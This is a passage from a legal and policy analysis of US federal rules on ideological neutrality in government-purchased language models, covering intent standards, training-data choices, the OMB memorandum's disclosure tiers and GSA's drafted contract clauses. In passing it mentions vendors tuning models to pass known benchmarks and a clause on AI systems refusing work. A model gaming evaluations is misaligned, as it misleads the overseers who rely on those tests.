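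None of these baselines is obviously right. The web overrepresents people who write a lot, including people paid to write. Surveys of experts may reflect the experts' own political leanings. Giving each side equal space works when two parties dispute wages, but it would also give half of a geography lesson to the claim that the earth is flat.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used LLMs to judge the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers defined neutrality in the prompt because, they explained, the concept "admits many interpretations". Under their definition, which they based on Wikipedia's policy, a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", separates facts from opinions and avoids exaggerating fringe views. This definition is more useful than anything in the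 order, but "proportionally" raises the baseline problem again. Wikipedia weighs views by their prominence in reliable published sources, so an editor must first decide which sources are reliable.

The Department of Energy tried to set a standard in its contract clause, under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This standard resembles equal treatment and makes good sense for parties, but it is too broad for viewpoints, because a truthful model has to disfavor the view that vaccines contain microchips.

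Software companies would prefer to know the test in advance. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, asked GSA to rely on widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A published test lets a developer see the baseline before it chooses its data, although a popular test can have a poor baseline too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that other technology companies also objected to the principles in comments on GSA's second draft. According to Will, GSA then removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" from its final clause but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Its testers will therefore still need to decide what counts as ideological and what baseline to use for comparison.

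### Purpose, knowledge and accident

A developer can slant a model on purpose, as a known side effect, or by accident. One developer might delete economics papers so that its model will favor a higher minimum wage. Another might give certain journals double weight because they are accurate, knowing from a trial run that this will also make the model more favorable to a higher minimum wage. A third might buy an archive of old books without knowing that they lean one way. The word "intentionally" clearly covers the first case but not the third. The second is harder because American law uses the word in two ways.

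The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work courts often follow, has published both definitions. In its Model Penal Code, which deals with crimes, "intentionally" means "purposely", so the person must want the result. Someone who is only practically certain that the result will follow acts "knowingly". In its Restatement of Torts, which deals with civil wrongs such as battery, a person intends a result if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain. By the tort definition, the developer that gave the journals double weight intended the slant if its trial run left little doubt that the slant would follow.

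Neither text governs an executive order on procurement. Discrimination law may offer a closer comparison, since it also asks whether someone made an otherwise lawful selection for a forbidden reason. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that preferred veterans for civil service jobs. Nearly all veterans in the state were men, so legislators could easily foresee that the law would disadvantage women. The Court held that foreseeing the harm did not establish a discriminatory purpose, which requires acting at least partly "because of" the harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. Under that test, a developer that favors journals for their accuracy acts in spite of any slant that results.

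The purpose definition also fits Trump's wording better. He prohibited encoding "judgments", and a developer that values a journal's accuracy hasn't made a judgment about wages. The verb "manipulate" in the first sentence of the principle also suggests a deliberate purpose. So does the Pentagon's complaint about ideological "tuning", which Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes as part of the Pentagon's idea of responsible AI. Rozenshtein treats "intentionally" as a real limit on the order.

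A serious objection is that if knowledge never counted, a developer could see a trial model start promoting one party and sell it anyway, as long as the developer had some other reason for its choice of data. An agency would still have a remedy, because it could argue that such a model isn't a neutral, nonpartisan tool, whatever the developer intended. The Department of Energy's ban on systematic favoritism doesn't require intent either.

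Counting knowledge as intent would also discourage testing. A developer that measured how each filter changed its model's political answers would gain the knowledge that made it liable, while a less careful competitor would not be liable. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that wouldn't cover a developer that never thought to look. "Intentionally" probably means purposely here, but a vendor that has seen a large slant in its own trials would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the tort definition, which counts knowledge as intent, is old and respected.

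People can disagree about what the developer wanted even in a famous case. Trump attributed altered pictures of historical figures to a model's DEI training. The Tech Policy Press opinion essay *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* blames the launch of that model, Gemini, on Google's rush to market and denies that an ideological program lay behind it. Both accounts could be partly true. Google may have wanted variety in pictures of people generally without wanting historically inaccurate Vikings. An agency's verdict would then depend on whether it regards the intended variety or the unintended inaccuracy as the judgment.

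### Seven hard cases

The table below applies the conditions to seven data choices, assuming the vendor has disclosed nothing. The last two columns cover only the data choice itself, although under the readings in those columns an agency could also complain about slanted answers. "Possible violation" means it is unclear whether unintentionally slanted answers "manipulate" anything.

| Data choice | Finished model's answers | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Wide reading |
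|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toxicity filter removes more text from one side | Balanced | Complies | Complies | Developer must justify the filter |
| Encyclopedias and journals count double, for accuracy | Lean on some policies | Possible violation | Complies, unless knowledge is intent | Developer must justify the weights |
| Developer drops an outlet for repeated errors | Unchanged | Complies | Complies | Developer must show it treats other outlets alike |
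| Developer drops an outlet for its politics | Unchanged | Complies | Probably complies, as nothing reached the outputs | Violation |
| Synthetic dialogues teach the model to give both sides | Balanced | Complies | Complies | Developer must justify its choice of topics |
| Developer uses an unfiltered web crawl that it knows leans | Lean | Possible violation | Complies, unless knowledge is intent | Developer must correct or justify the lean |
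| Raters happen to share one political leaning | Lean | Possible violation | Complies, unless the developer chose them for it | Developer must correct or justify the lean |

Toxicity filters, which remove abusive text, often change a corpus's political balance less than complaints about them suggest. If a corpus has 1,000 political posts from each side and the filter removes 80 from one side and 40 from the other, the first side loses twice as many posts, but its share of the remaining posts falls only from 50% to about 49% (920 of 1,880). If the filter removed 800 and 400, the share would fall to 25%. A critic who reports only the two-to-one ratio omits each side's share of the remaining posts, which matters most for the model.

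Giving encyclopedias extra weight can become controversial when a developer has to choose between them. Wikipedia and Grokipedia compete partly over which is less biased, so counting one double and leaving out the other could look like taking sides. The developer can defend its choice with error rates or the quality of citations, but would have much more trouble doing so if its internal messages discussed which encyclopedia was "ours".

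The two outlet cases may involve the same deletion. A developer that dislikes an outlet's politics can almost always find errors in its articles, so its stated reason proves little. A better test is whether it treated similar outlets the same way. If it dropped a conservative site with five serious errors per 1,000 articles and kept a progressive site with eight, its reliability explanation is hard to believe. Courts use this kind of comparison in employment cases to test whether an employer's stated reason for a firing is a pretext. Motives can also be mixed, and Feeney's phrase "at least in part" suggests that a genuine concern about errors wouldn't excuse an accompanying political motive. Dropping a single outlet probably still encodes no ideological judgment, though dropping forty for the same reason might.

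Synthetic dialogues are conversations that a developer writes, or has another model write, as training examples. Using them to teach balance is about the most deliberate political intervention in the table, but it is also the most obvious way to make a model neutral, so it would be perverse to read the ban as prohibiting it. It still involves a judgment, because someone has to choose which topics deserve two sides. Few people would object to including minimum wages. Including the safety of measles vaccines would sacrifice truth to balance. A developer that left out abortion because it thought the answer was obvious would be encoding its own view.

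The unfiltered crawl is the opposite case. The developer knew about the slant and decided to leave it alone, though it can say that it did nothing. Correcting the slant would require it to sort text by political outlook and add or remove some, which is more deliberate than leaving the crawl unchanged. A strict rule against political data choices would therefore protect whatever slant the web has. The middle reading avoids this result, since a developer that rebalances a corpus to reduce a slant isn't trying to promote a side. It will still have to defend the baseline it used.

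A developer's state of mind about its raters can change over time. A company might hire 200 raters in one city because its office is there, then discover a year later that most of them support the same party. Any political slant in their ratings up to that point is accidental. If the company uses the same raters for its next model, it accepts the risk of slant knowingly, and if it keeps them because it likes the slant, the slant is intentional.

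### When the user can see the judgment

The order exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The first part of this exemption lets a developer train its model on thousands of partisan campaign speeches, as long as the model gives partisan answers only to users who ask for them.

The order could allow many ideological choices about data if developers disclose them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires developers to disclose any intentional steering, according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). Section 4 of the order supports his reading. It describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and lets vendors meet it with documentation. It doesn't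 require the disclosure to appear inside the product, so on Chilson's view a data card, a short public description of a dataset, could be enough.

The words "readily" and "end user" count against treating a document sent to a contracting officer as sufficient disclosure. The end user is the benefits clerk who types in a question, and the clerk will probably never see that document. The judgment itself must also be accessible, and a description of the data may not reveal it. A vendor could write "We removed 212 websites that fell below our quality threshold" without disclosing any view about wages. Disclosing the judgment would mean writing something like "We removed research predicting large job losses because we support a higher minimum wage," which no company is likely to publish. The exception will therefore be most useful to developers with a defensible judgment to disclose, such as a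 preference for peer-reviewed research.

Publishing the whole corpus wouldn't solve the problem. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's final clause defines a "Fully Open Model" partly as one whose training datasets are publicly available for inspection. Someone could search such a dataset for years without noticing that some economics papers were missing. A system prompt can state a judgment in one sentence of plain English, but even then the reader may not know how that sentence affects the answers. *Prompt Governance* (2026), a paper on rules for system prompts, notes that Vought left them out of his memorandum's section on model evaluations, and infers an assumption that reading the prompt is sufficient. That assumption is less safe still for training data, because even the developer has difficulty predicting how the data will affect a particular answer.

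A data card should probably count if the user can reach it from the product and it states the judgment and the subjects affected in plain language. A notice below the chat window saying "On wage policy, this model gives more weight to research that supports an increase" would satisfy almost any interpretation. The same sentence on page 40 of a report on the developer's website would satisfy Chilson's interpretation but not a natural reading of "readily".

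The truth-seeking principle has no exception for disclosure, so a notice wouldn't help a vendor whose model misstated the evidence on jobs because papers were missing from its training data. An agency could also argue that a model with a disclosed partisan agenda is still not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. The clause that Department of Energy contractors sign is stricter than the order. It allows a model to depart from neutral answers on "a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", but not because the vendor has disclosed a slant.

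### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

Truth-seeking gives developers a reason to prefer some sources to others. News From The States reports the example of textbooks from the 1980s, which are now largely outdated. A model trained on them would give worse answers than one trained on a larger and more varied collection. The Energy Department applies the same idea by requiring contractors to promote factual answers through measures that include "curated data sources". But its clause also prohibits favoring any viewpoint, and critics can say that almost any choice of sources favors the viewpoints in them.

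Some critics fear that vendors will respond by deleting whole subjects. A former official told Government Executive (2025) that the truth-seeking principle fits poorly with Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The official thought this seemed to suggest removing such data from training, which would "almost certainly introduce biases". The essay in Tech Policy Press similarly warns about models trained without climate science. These fears may be reasonable predictions of how nervous companies will behave, but the order's text gives them little support, because it never mentions climate change and contains no list of banned data. A model trained without climate science would also do badly on factual questions about it.

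Unconscious bias, which Trump named in the order, is a harder scientific example. Psychologists measure it with timed tests, such as one of how quickly people pair Black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Many people make some pairings faster than others. Researchers disagree about how well these scores predict the way people treat others. Suppose a developer gives psychology journals double weight, and its model begins to discuss unconscious bias as an established phenomenon.

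A critic could say that academic psychologists are mostly on the left, so the developer has imported their assumptions about which questions deserve study and which findings deserve attention. The developer can reply that the journals also published the research that casts doubt on the tests, and that a model trained on the journals will describe those doubts better than one trained on newspaper columns or corporate training brochures. The critic's best response is that weighting papers by citations would favor famous early findings over later failures to confirm them. That is a good objection, but it calls for a better selection rule and doesn't show that selecting for reliability is ideological. The model could then satisfy both principles by reporting what the tests find, explaining the dispute over what they predict, and letting the user decide whether employers should act on the results.

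The "misgender" incident raises the moral question of whether it is wrong to refer to transgender people by pronouns they reject, which research cannot settle. A developer's toxicity filter might classify deliberate misgendering as harassment and remove posts that contain it. A critic would object that this choice presupposes that misgendering is wrong. Along with cruel posts, the filter would remove sincere arguments by people who believe that pronouns should follow sex, and the model would learn only the opposing view, as ordinary good manners.

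The developer's best reply is that it has no neutral option, and it is right that any default will strike somebody as taking sides. The model must use some pronoun, and if it learns from posts that demean people, it may demean the people an agency serves. The critic can accept that and still propose a narrower filter, one that removes threats and insults from every side and keeps the arguments. The critic seems to be right about the filter, since a developer can protect people from abuse without removing a position that many voters hold. Intent is also easier to infer here than with a general filter for insults, because the developer's rule names the disputed view as a reason for removal, even if the developer's main aim was to reduce harassment.

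The model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse was probably not repeating its developer's view, since few people on either side of the dispute would agree with that answer. It may have learned a rule about courtesy from its training examples and applied it where nobody expected. If so, one of the three incidents that Trump used to justify the order was an accident, which his ban on intentional encoding would not cover.

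## What the White House guidance asks vendors about training

An agency that wants to know whether a slant in a model's answers was deliberate has to find out how the developer built the model. What it asks will depend mainly on Vought's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. The memorandum is only seven pages long (Kraus, 2025, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*), and nearly everything in it about training is in a four-page appendix. Its language is drier than the order's, and "woke" appears only where Vought cites the order's title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the text to how the government would treat high-risk contracts.

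Agencies must obtain "sufficient information from the vendor" to determine whether an LLM complies with the two principles. The guidance doesn't define "sufficient", but it sets out the minimum information that agencies must request in every LLM solicitation and an enhanced tier that they may add. When a model is part of a larger software product, agencies must also ask how the model was developed and how it operates.

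### What agencies must request

Under the minimum tier, agencies must request four items. The first is an acceptable use policy, in which the developer states what customers may and may not do with the model. The others are "model, system, and/or data cards", user resources such as tutorials and developer guides, and a way for users to send feedback to the vendor, which can be an email inbox.

Of these, only the cards are likely to contain anything about training. A model card summarizes a model, and a system card summarizes the product built around it. Vought writes that the cards often include "summaries of the training process", along with known risks and benchmark scores, but he doesn't make this a requirement. He also acknowledges that it is uncommon for a vendor to produce all three types (model, system and data cards). So a vendor with a model card and no data card has presumably met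 the minimum, even if the model card has only one sentence about the training data.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which says the model was trained on "diverse datasets" that include public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. That could describe almost any large corpus. If a developer deleted every economics paper that found large job losses from a $15 minimum wage, the description would still be true.

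The feedback channel is for reporting "outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles". Vought uses almost the same words when he tells agencies to set up their own reporting process for employees. Both processes cover a model's answers, such as a slanted reply about wages, but the memorandum has no procedure for reporting slanted training data.

### What agencies may add

An agency may request more if its planned use of a model calls for it, and Vought suggests that models facing the public may need the extra documentation. He groups the additional information under four headings. The first is "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", which sounds like an inquiry into training data. Its six items are these:

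| What the agency may ask about | What the answer could reveal about training data |
|---|---|
| Actions that affect the factuality and grounding of outputs | Filtering, source weights or added reference works, if the vendor mentions them |
| System prompts, particularly on incomplete, contradictory or debatable information | Usually nothing |
| Types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict | Usually nothing |
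| Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke biased answers | Symptoms of slanted data, but not the data |
| Training or development outside the United States | The kind of work and the country |
| Changes made to comply with any government other than the US federal government | Text added or removed to satisfy such a government |

Despite the heading, system prompts and output filters steer a model that has already been trained, and red teaming is a form of testing. None of the six items calls for the training corpus, a list of its sources or a measure of its political make-up.

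Kraus notes that the last item covers American states as well as foreign countries. It could also uncover a political deletion, but only one that a government required. A developer that removed passages about the Tiananmen Square massacre to satisfy Chinese censors would presumably have to disclose that if an agency asked, but a developer that removed the economics papers on its own initiative would not.

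The factuality item comes closest to ordinary data curation. Deleting the economics papers could make a model's statements about job losses less accurate, so a complete answer to this item should mention the deletion. In practice, a vendor would probably describe only what it did to make the model more accurate. The item also fits truth-seeking better than neutrality. If the model still quoted the correct job figures but had learned to recommend the raise anyway, the vendor could say that nothing it did had affected factuality.

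Strangely, Vought included no matching item on actions that affect political balance, even though neutrality is the principle that places a duty directly on developers. This is probably because he based his list largely on the documents Trump named in the order, such as system prompts and evaluations.

The other three headings concern testing and control of the finished product:

- **Model evaluations.** Agencies may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics. They may also ask for benchmark scores that compare a model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages if necessary.
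- **Enterprise-level controls.** These include instructions that an agency can add to the system prompt, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources. A citation can show a user which web page supports an answer, but it doesn't reveal which texts taught the model to prefer one argument over another.
- **Third-party modifications.** A vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose its own system prompts, filters, classifiers and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training, so this item does reach some training data, though Vought lists it as one of several "controls" on a model's output.

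Vought introduces these headings with "such as", so an agency can ask about other matters "directly relevant to the Principles". It could ask, for example, "Did you exclude or down-weight any source because of its political outlook?" That question is directly relevant to the ban on encoding ideological judgments, and a vendor could answer it in a paragraph. A demand for every website in the corpus would be harder to justify, because most of the list would be irrelevant to both principles. The permission to ask further questions therefore fits the middle reading better than the wide one.

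### Limits on what agencies can learn

Vought repeats the order's advice against compelling vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data". His only example is a model's weights, and he doesn't mention training data in this passage. A developer would say that the make-up of its corpus is just as sensitive, because a competitor could copy it. This is a strong argument against disclosing a full list of sources and how heavily each one was used, but a weak one against disclosing a two-page summary of filtering rules. The guidance also only discourages such demands, so an agency that really needed sensitive data could still ask for it.

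Resellers depend on the developer for information and for changes to the product, and Vought tells agencies to take this into account when they apply the requirements. Two agencies could therefore buy the same LLM from different sellers and receive very different documents. The Pentagon adopted the same approach in its October 2026 guidance. Harper quotes an attachment that repeats, almost word for word, Vought's statement that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information.

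Vought's memorandum makes no exception to the duty to obtain sufficient information, even when a reseller can't find out enough, so a strict contracting officer might look for another seller. The memorandum also allows a more relaxed officer to decide that good test results are sufficient and that the history of the corpus doesn't matter.

Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to LLMs they acquire under a free, open-source license, but they should still set up procedures to check, before use, whether such a model fits the principles. Most developers of these models release the weights but not the training data. A few release both, so the exemption includes the models whose training data an agency could most easily inspect.

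### What happens if a vendor gets it wrong

Under the guidance, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material to eligibility and payment." Vought says this is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring reads the instruction as covering both tiers of documentation and warns that a vendor could also face protests from rival bidders, suspension from federal contracting, or liability under the False Claims Act.

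The word "material" matters particularly for that act because a false statement generally creates liability only if it was material to the government's decision to pay. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court held that labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether the requirement is material but doesn't settle the question. A judge would also consider, for example, whether the agency usually pays vendors that violate the same requirement.

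This instruction makes false answers about training riskier for vendors, but it also gives them a reason not to volunteer true ones. A vendor that states that no political criteria entered its data selection, when its engineers had dropped forty outlets for their politics, has made a false statement on a subject the contract may call material. If the agency had not asked about data selection, the vendor would be much safer writing nothing about it.

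Vought's memorandum is due to expire on December 11, 2027. Agencies would then lose the common list of documents to request, including the few items that relate to training. The order itself has no expiry date, and its instruction to put the Unbiased AI Principles into contracts would remain. Contracts signed by then would keep their terms.

### Models that agencies build themselves

Vought expects more information about training from an agency that develops its own language model than from a commercial vendor, which can meet the minimum tier without explaining its pretraining. The agency's documentation should show how it integrated the principles "over the lifecycle of development". At a minimum, it should address how the agency conducted "the pre-training and training of the model", how it evaluated the model, what controls it built in, and how its developers consider user feedback.

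The phrase about the lifecycle is the memorandum's best support for the wide reading. If the principles applied only to finished answers, an agency would have little reason to document how it had integrated them during pretraining. A defender of the wide reading could add that the principles must mean the same thing no matter who trained the model, so they must also cover a vendor's pretraining, even if agencies ask vendors about it less forcefully.

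But access explains the difference at least as well. An agency already has the records of its own training, so trade secrets and resellers don't limit what it can see. It can also use those records to find the cause of a slanted answer, which would be useful even under the narrow reading. Vought asks the agency to describe the work, in a passage on factors for deciding whether to apply the requirements to such models at all. He doesn't ask it to show that its corpus was politically balanced, and he doesn't specify what a balanced corpus would contain.

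### The complaint that vendors grade themselves

Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls the memorandum a good starting point but thinks it relies too heavily on vendors. It doesn't request the sources of training data, specify which training steps vendors should describe, or set a minimum level of detail for the cards. She argues that agencies need this information to judge bias because a model's answers reflect the text it learned from. She also objects that vendors supply their own benchmark scores, which they can improve by optimizing for well-known tests.

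Earlier guidance from the Office of Management and Budget partly answers the objection about testing. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum that Vought signed in April, requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate AI systems regularly. When agencies conduct independent evaluations, they must use test data that the vendor can't see. They may let the vendor do the testing instead, but then they must watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable. Hickok acknowledges the April requirement for independent evaluation and complains that Vought didn't repeat it in December. But Vought described the December memorandum as a complement to the April one, so the older rules still apply. Testing under those rules would mostly show an agency how a model behaves, and the model's data sources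 could remain unknown.

Hickok's criticism of how the guidance treats existing contracts is harder to answer. She calls the instruction to modify them only "to the extent practicable" a "massive loophole", because most major developers already had federal contracts when she wrote in March 2026. xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI had a $1 contract running until August 2026. The April memorandum doesn't close this gap. It covers new contracts only if the solicitation came out on or after September 30, 2025 (180 days after April 3), so it almost certainly doesn't cover xAI's deal. The gap shrinks over time, since both contracts were due to end before Vought's December 2027 expiry date, and any extension should add the new terms.

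Hickok gives the example of Grok. Her organization and others had warned OMB that the model was neither objective nor neutral, citing outputs that included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. She reports that the administration expanded its use of Grok anyway. The principles can therefore support complaints from Trump's critics as well as his allies. This complaint was about Grok's answers, so making it didn't require seeing the training data.

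She is less persuasive when she objects that complaints usually go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. Agencies must also create a process for their own users to report violations, so federal employees should have another way to complain, though a member of the public who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot may not.

The main reply to Hickok is that Vought was following the order, which directed OMB to avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude. Requiring complete data inventories from every vendor would have been hard to reconcile with that. But the reply doesn't address her more modest criticisms. Vought could have required a one-page summary of data sources and filtering rules while leaving developers free to choose both.

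### The reading that fits the memorandum

The memorandum best fits the narrow reading when taken as a description of what agencies will normally check. Its minimum tier doesn't require vendors to disclose any specific fact about training data, and the violations it tells users to report are outputs. Most of the enhanced items concern behavior, testing or controls. Vought does ask about some training activities, but an agency can investigate why a model gave an answer without having a rule about how the model was trained.

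Vought also repeated the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments, without limiting it to post-training, and left agencies free to ask about any action directly relevant to that ban. An agency that adopts the middle reading can therefore apply it under the memorandum, but will have to write the key question itself. Some agencies have gone further in their contracts. The Department of Energy, for example, requires notice of certain changes to training data sources. An agency that asks only for the items on Vought's minimum list could buy the model whose developer deleted the economics papers, receive every document it requested, and never learn of the deletion.

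## How agency contract clauses treat training data

A vendor owes the government only what its contract requires, so the wording of agency clauses determines whether the order's principles apply to a company's training data. GSA has released three versions of its clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The March 2026 draft repeated the order's word "developed" but didn't mention training data in its rule on ideological judgments. The June draft listed "training data selection" as one way to break that rule. The final text, effective October 19, has no rule on ideological judgments, but it requires contractors to make an effort to train their models for accuracy.

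These changes matter beyond GSA because other agencies buy through its contracts. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA intended the clause for contracts including the Federal Supply Schedule, GSA's catalog of standing contracts with commercial sellers. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) points out that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies place a substantial share of the orders under GSA's contracts.

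### Three versions of GSA's clause

The table compares GSA's March draft with the June draft and the final text. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, quotes much of the June draft. The Coalition is an association of companies that sell to the government. Will quotes the main terms of the final text.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
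|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| What the duty covers | Developing and monitoring the system under both principles | The same | Designing, training and configuring the model for factual accuracy |
| Ideological judgments | No intentional encoding | No intentional embedding "through methods such as training data selection" | No ban |
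| Government testing | With its own undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but it must disclose them if it acts on the results | Right to test kept, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Separate terms for four roles in the supply chain | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
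| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

GSA's March draft didn't define "commercial efforts", but the phrase suggests the steps a company would take for any business customer. Few companies would rebuild a pretraining corpus for one customer, so a vendor could probably have met this standard without changing its corpus. Contractors would also have had to make the same efforts to implement new OMB directives on AI, when asked, during the life of the contract, so OMB could have changed vendors' training obligations after they signed. The parties could have renegotiated the terms on data rights and portability for a particular order, but not the terms on the principles.

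GSA also left out the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. Without that exception, a developer that trained a model on partisan speeches so the model could write one when asked would have had to argue that it had encoded a skill and not a judgment. That argument is reasonable, but less certain than relying on an exception.

Another term in the March draft barred an AI system from refusing work because of its provider's policies. GSA added that this term did not "require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights", but it put no such limit on the principles. Lawyers often infer that a drafter who includes a limit in one place and omits it in another did so deliberately. On that view, an agency could have asked a vendor to retrain a model that violated the principles, though the vendor could have replied that retraining for a single customer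 went beyond commercial efforts. In June, GSA deleted the term on refusals, including the sentence about retraining.

The principles were the only part of the clause that became stricter in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block. GSA dropped diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. But contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and they could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to a provider's commercial practices. GSA also listed ways of embedding a judgment: training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model with the user's question.

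This was the closest GSA came to adopting the middle reading, under which the principles cover data choices made to slant answers. A vendor could no longer have argued that its pretraining corpus was outside the rule, but its data choices would have violated the rule only if it had intentionally used them to embed a judgment.

GSA also confined the ban to judgments in "Data Outputs", meaning content a model generates in performing the contract. A corpus that slanted only the answers given to private customers would not have broken the rule. This limit reduces the concern about regulating speech outside the contract, but doesn't remove it where a developer uses one corpus for all its customers.

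The order forbids "developers" from encoding judgments, whereas GSA forbade "the Contractor" from embedding them. Suppose a reseller offers an agency a model without knowing that its developer deleted economics papers to promote a higher minimum wage. The reseller has not intentionally embedded a judgment. The agency would have had to rely on the reseller's separate promise to ensure that the model was "developed" under the principles, or on any terms the reseller had managed to pass on to the developer.

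The June draft would have required a contractor to give 30 days' notice before any training change made to comply with a foreign government's law or policy. The contractor would also have had to report any change that materially increased "output bias" within seven days of identifying it. If a developer rebalanced its corpus for its own reasons, the contractor would have had to report the change only if it noticed that the answers had become materially more biased.

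### Training on the government's own data

The strictest rule on training data in GSA's two drafts barred contractors from using an agency's prompts, or the model's answers to them, to train models for other customers. GSA wanted to keep official information confidential, but the rule would also have made slanted models harder to correct.

The June draft prohibited using feedback that contains government data to improve a system, except in performing the contract. If a labor official reported a one-sided answer to a question about a $15 minimum wage, both the question and the answer would be government data. The developer could have used them to correct the agency's own version, but not to train its general model. For that, it would have had to write a similar example from scratch. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that this kind of rule would stop companies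 from fixing defects in products that the government also uses. It asked GSA to delete the rule or at least allow the use of aggregated feedback with identifying details removed. Allowing aggregated feedback seems a sensible compromise, because a developer can learn that its model is slanted on wages without keeping the official's exact words.

### What commenters said about the June draft

GSA received more than 75 comments by its August deadline. ACT, a trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, raised the objection that dealt most directly with data in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). No developer can train on everything ever written, so every developer intentionally selects its data. ACT concluded that a ban on intentionally embedding judgments through data selection would put "virtually all LLMs" in violation. It asked GSA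 to exempt "ordinary, good-faith training-data decisions".

ACT conflates two intentions. Developers always intend to select data, but the June draft's ban required an intent to embed a partisan or ideological judgment. Similarly, an editor who cuts an article to 800 words chooses every cut deliberately without trying to mislead anyone. On this reading, the ban would have applied to few ordinary developers.

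The exemption would still have helped a developer that gives accurate journals extra weight knowing that this will tilt the model's answers, because it is unclear whether a known side effect counts as intended. It would not have protected a developer that deleted research to promote a policy.

ACT's objection to the testing terms was stronger. Under the June draft, the government could test a model against the principles at any time and keep its methods secret until it relied on them to act against the contractor. A company might interpret neutrality sensibly, spend heavily on its model and then lose the contract because an official interpreted the word differently. Agencies could also disagree with one another. ACT accepted that the government has a reason to keep the tests secret, because companies that know the exact questions can train a model to pass them. It therefore asked only for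 a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign, and a reasonable time to correct problems.

BSA saw a contradiction in the principles paragraph. Contractors had to keep improving how they detect and reduce bias, but the ban on ideological judgments seemed to rule out filtering a model's outputs. BSA read the ban too broadly, since a filter that removes insults from every side embeds no partisan judgment. But its confusion is understandable, because GSA never explained whether a vendor that finds a political slant in its model may add or remove data to correct it.

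The Coalition objected to the unqualified requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every current model makes factual errors. It also argued that neutrality and accuracy are "substantially a function of the underlying model's training data", its weights and its base configuration, and depend much less on the system prompts or document lookups an integrator adds. If that is right, GSA had good reason to mention training data. The Coalition instead concluded that only the developer can make a model neutral and that a seller should be liable only for problems its own conduct caused.

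Civil liberties groups wanted the principles removed for a different reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn jointly wrote that the principles were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. They thought undefined standards, together with the government's private benchmarks, could pressure developers to change their models to suit a particular administration. But they urged GSA to keep the clause's privacy and security protections. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Will reports that Palantir called the clause anti-commercial and argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a rule for the entire government.

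### Sellers that did not train the model

Many commenters were sellers that cannot see or change a model's training data. For example, a consulting firm might sell an agency a chatbot that answers questions about wage law. The firm writes the system prompt, a cloud company runs the software, and a third company trained the model. If the training data makes the chatbot's answers favor one party, the agency will complain to the consulting firm because its contract is with that firm, even though the firm has never seen the data.

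The June draft gave the firm two ways to show diligence. It could pass the relevant terms on to the developer, or get a statement from someone with authority there that the developer had met them. The Coalition considered neither realistic. Major developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and don't sign separate statements for each customer's government contract. BSA described the firm's task as making requirements "flow up", since a small buyer would be imposing conditions on a much larger supplier.

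BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop LLMs, although its members include OpenAI as well as firms that build on other companies' models. It also wanted to replace the mandatory developer terms with a duty to disclose which models a product uses, so that the government could decide whether to buy it. This disclosure would be easy, but it would give an agency only the models' names. The agency would still have to ask the developer about the training data.

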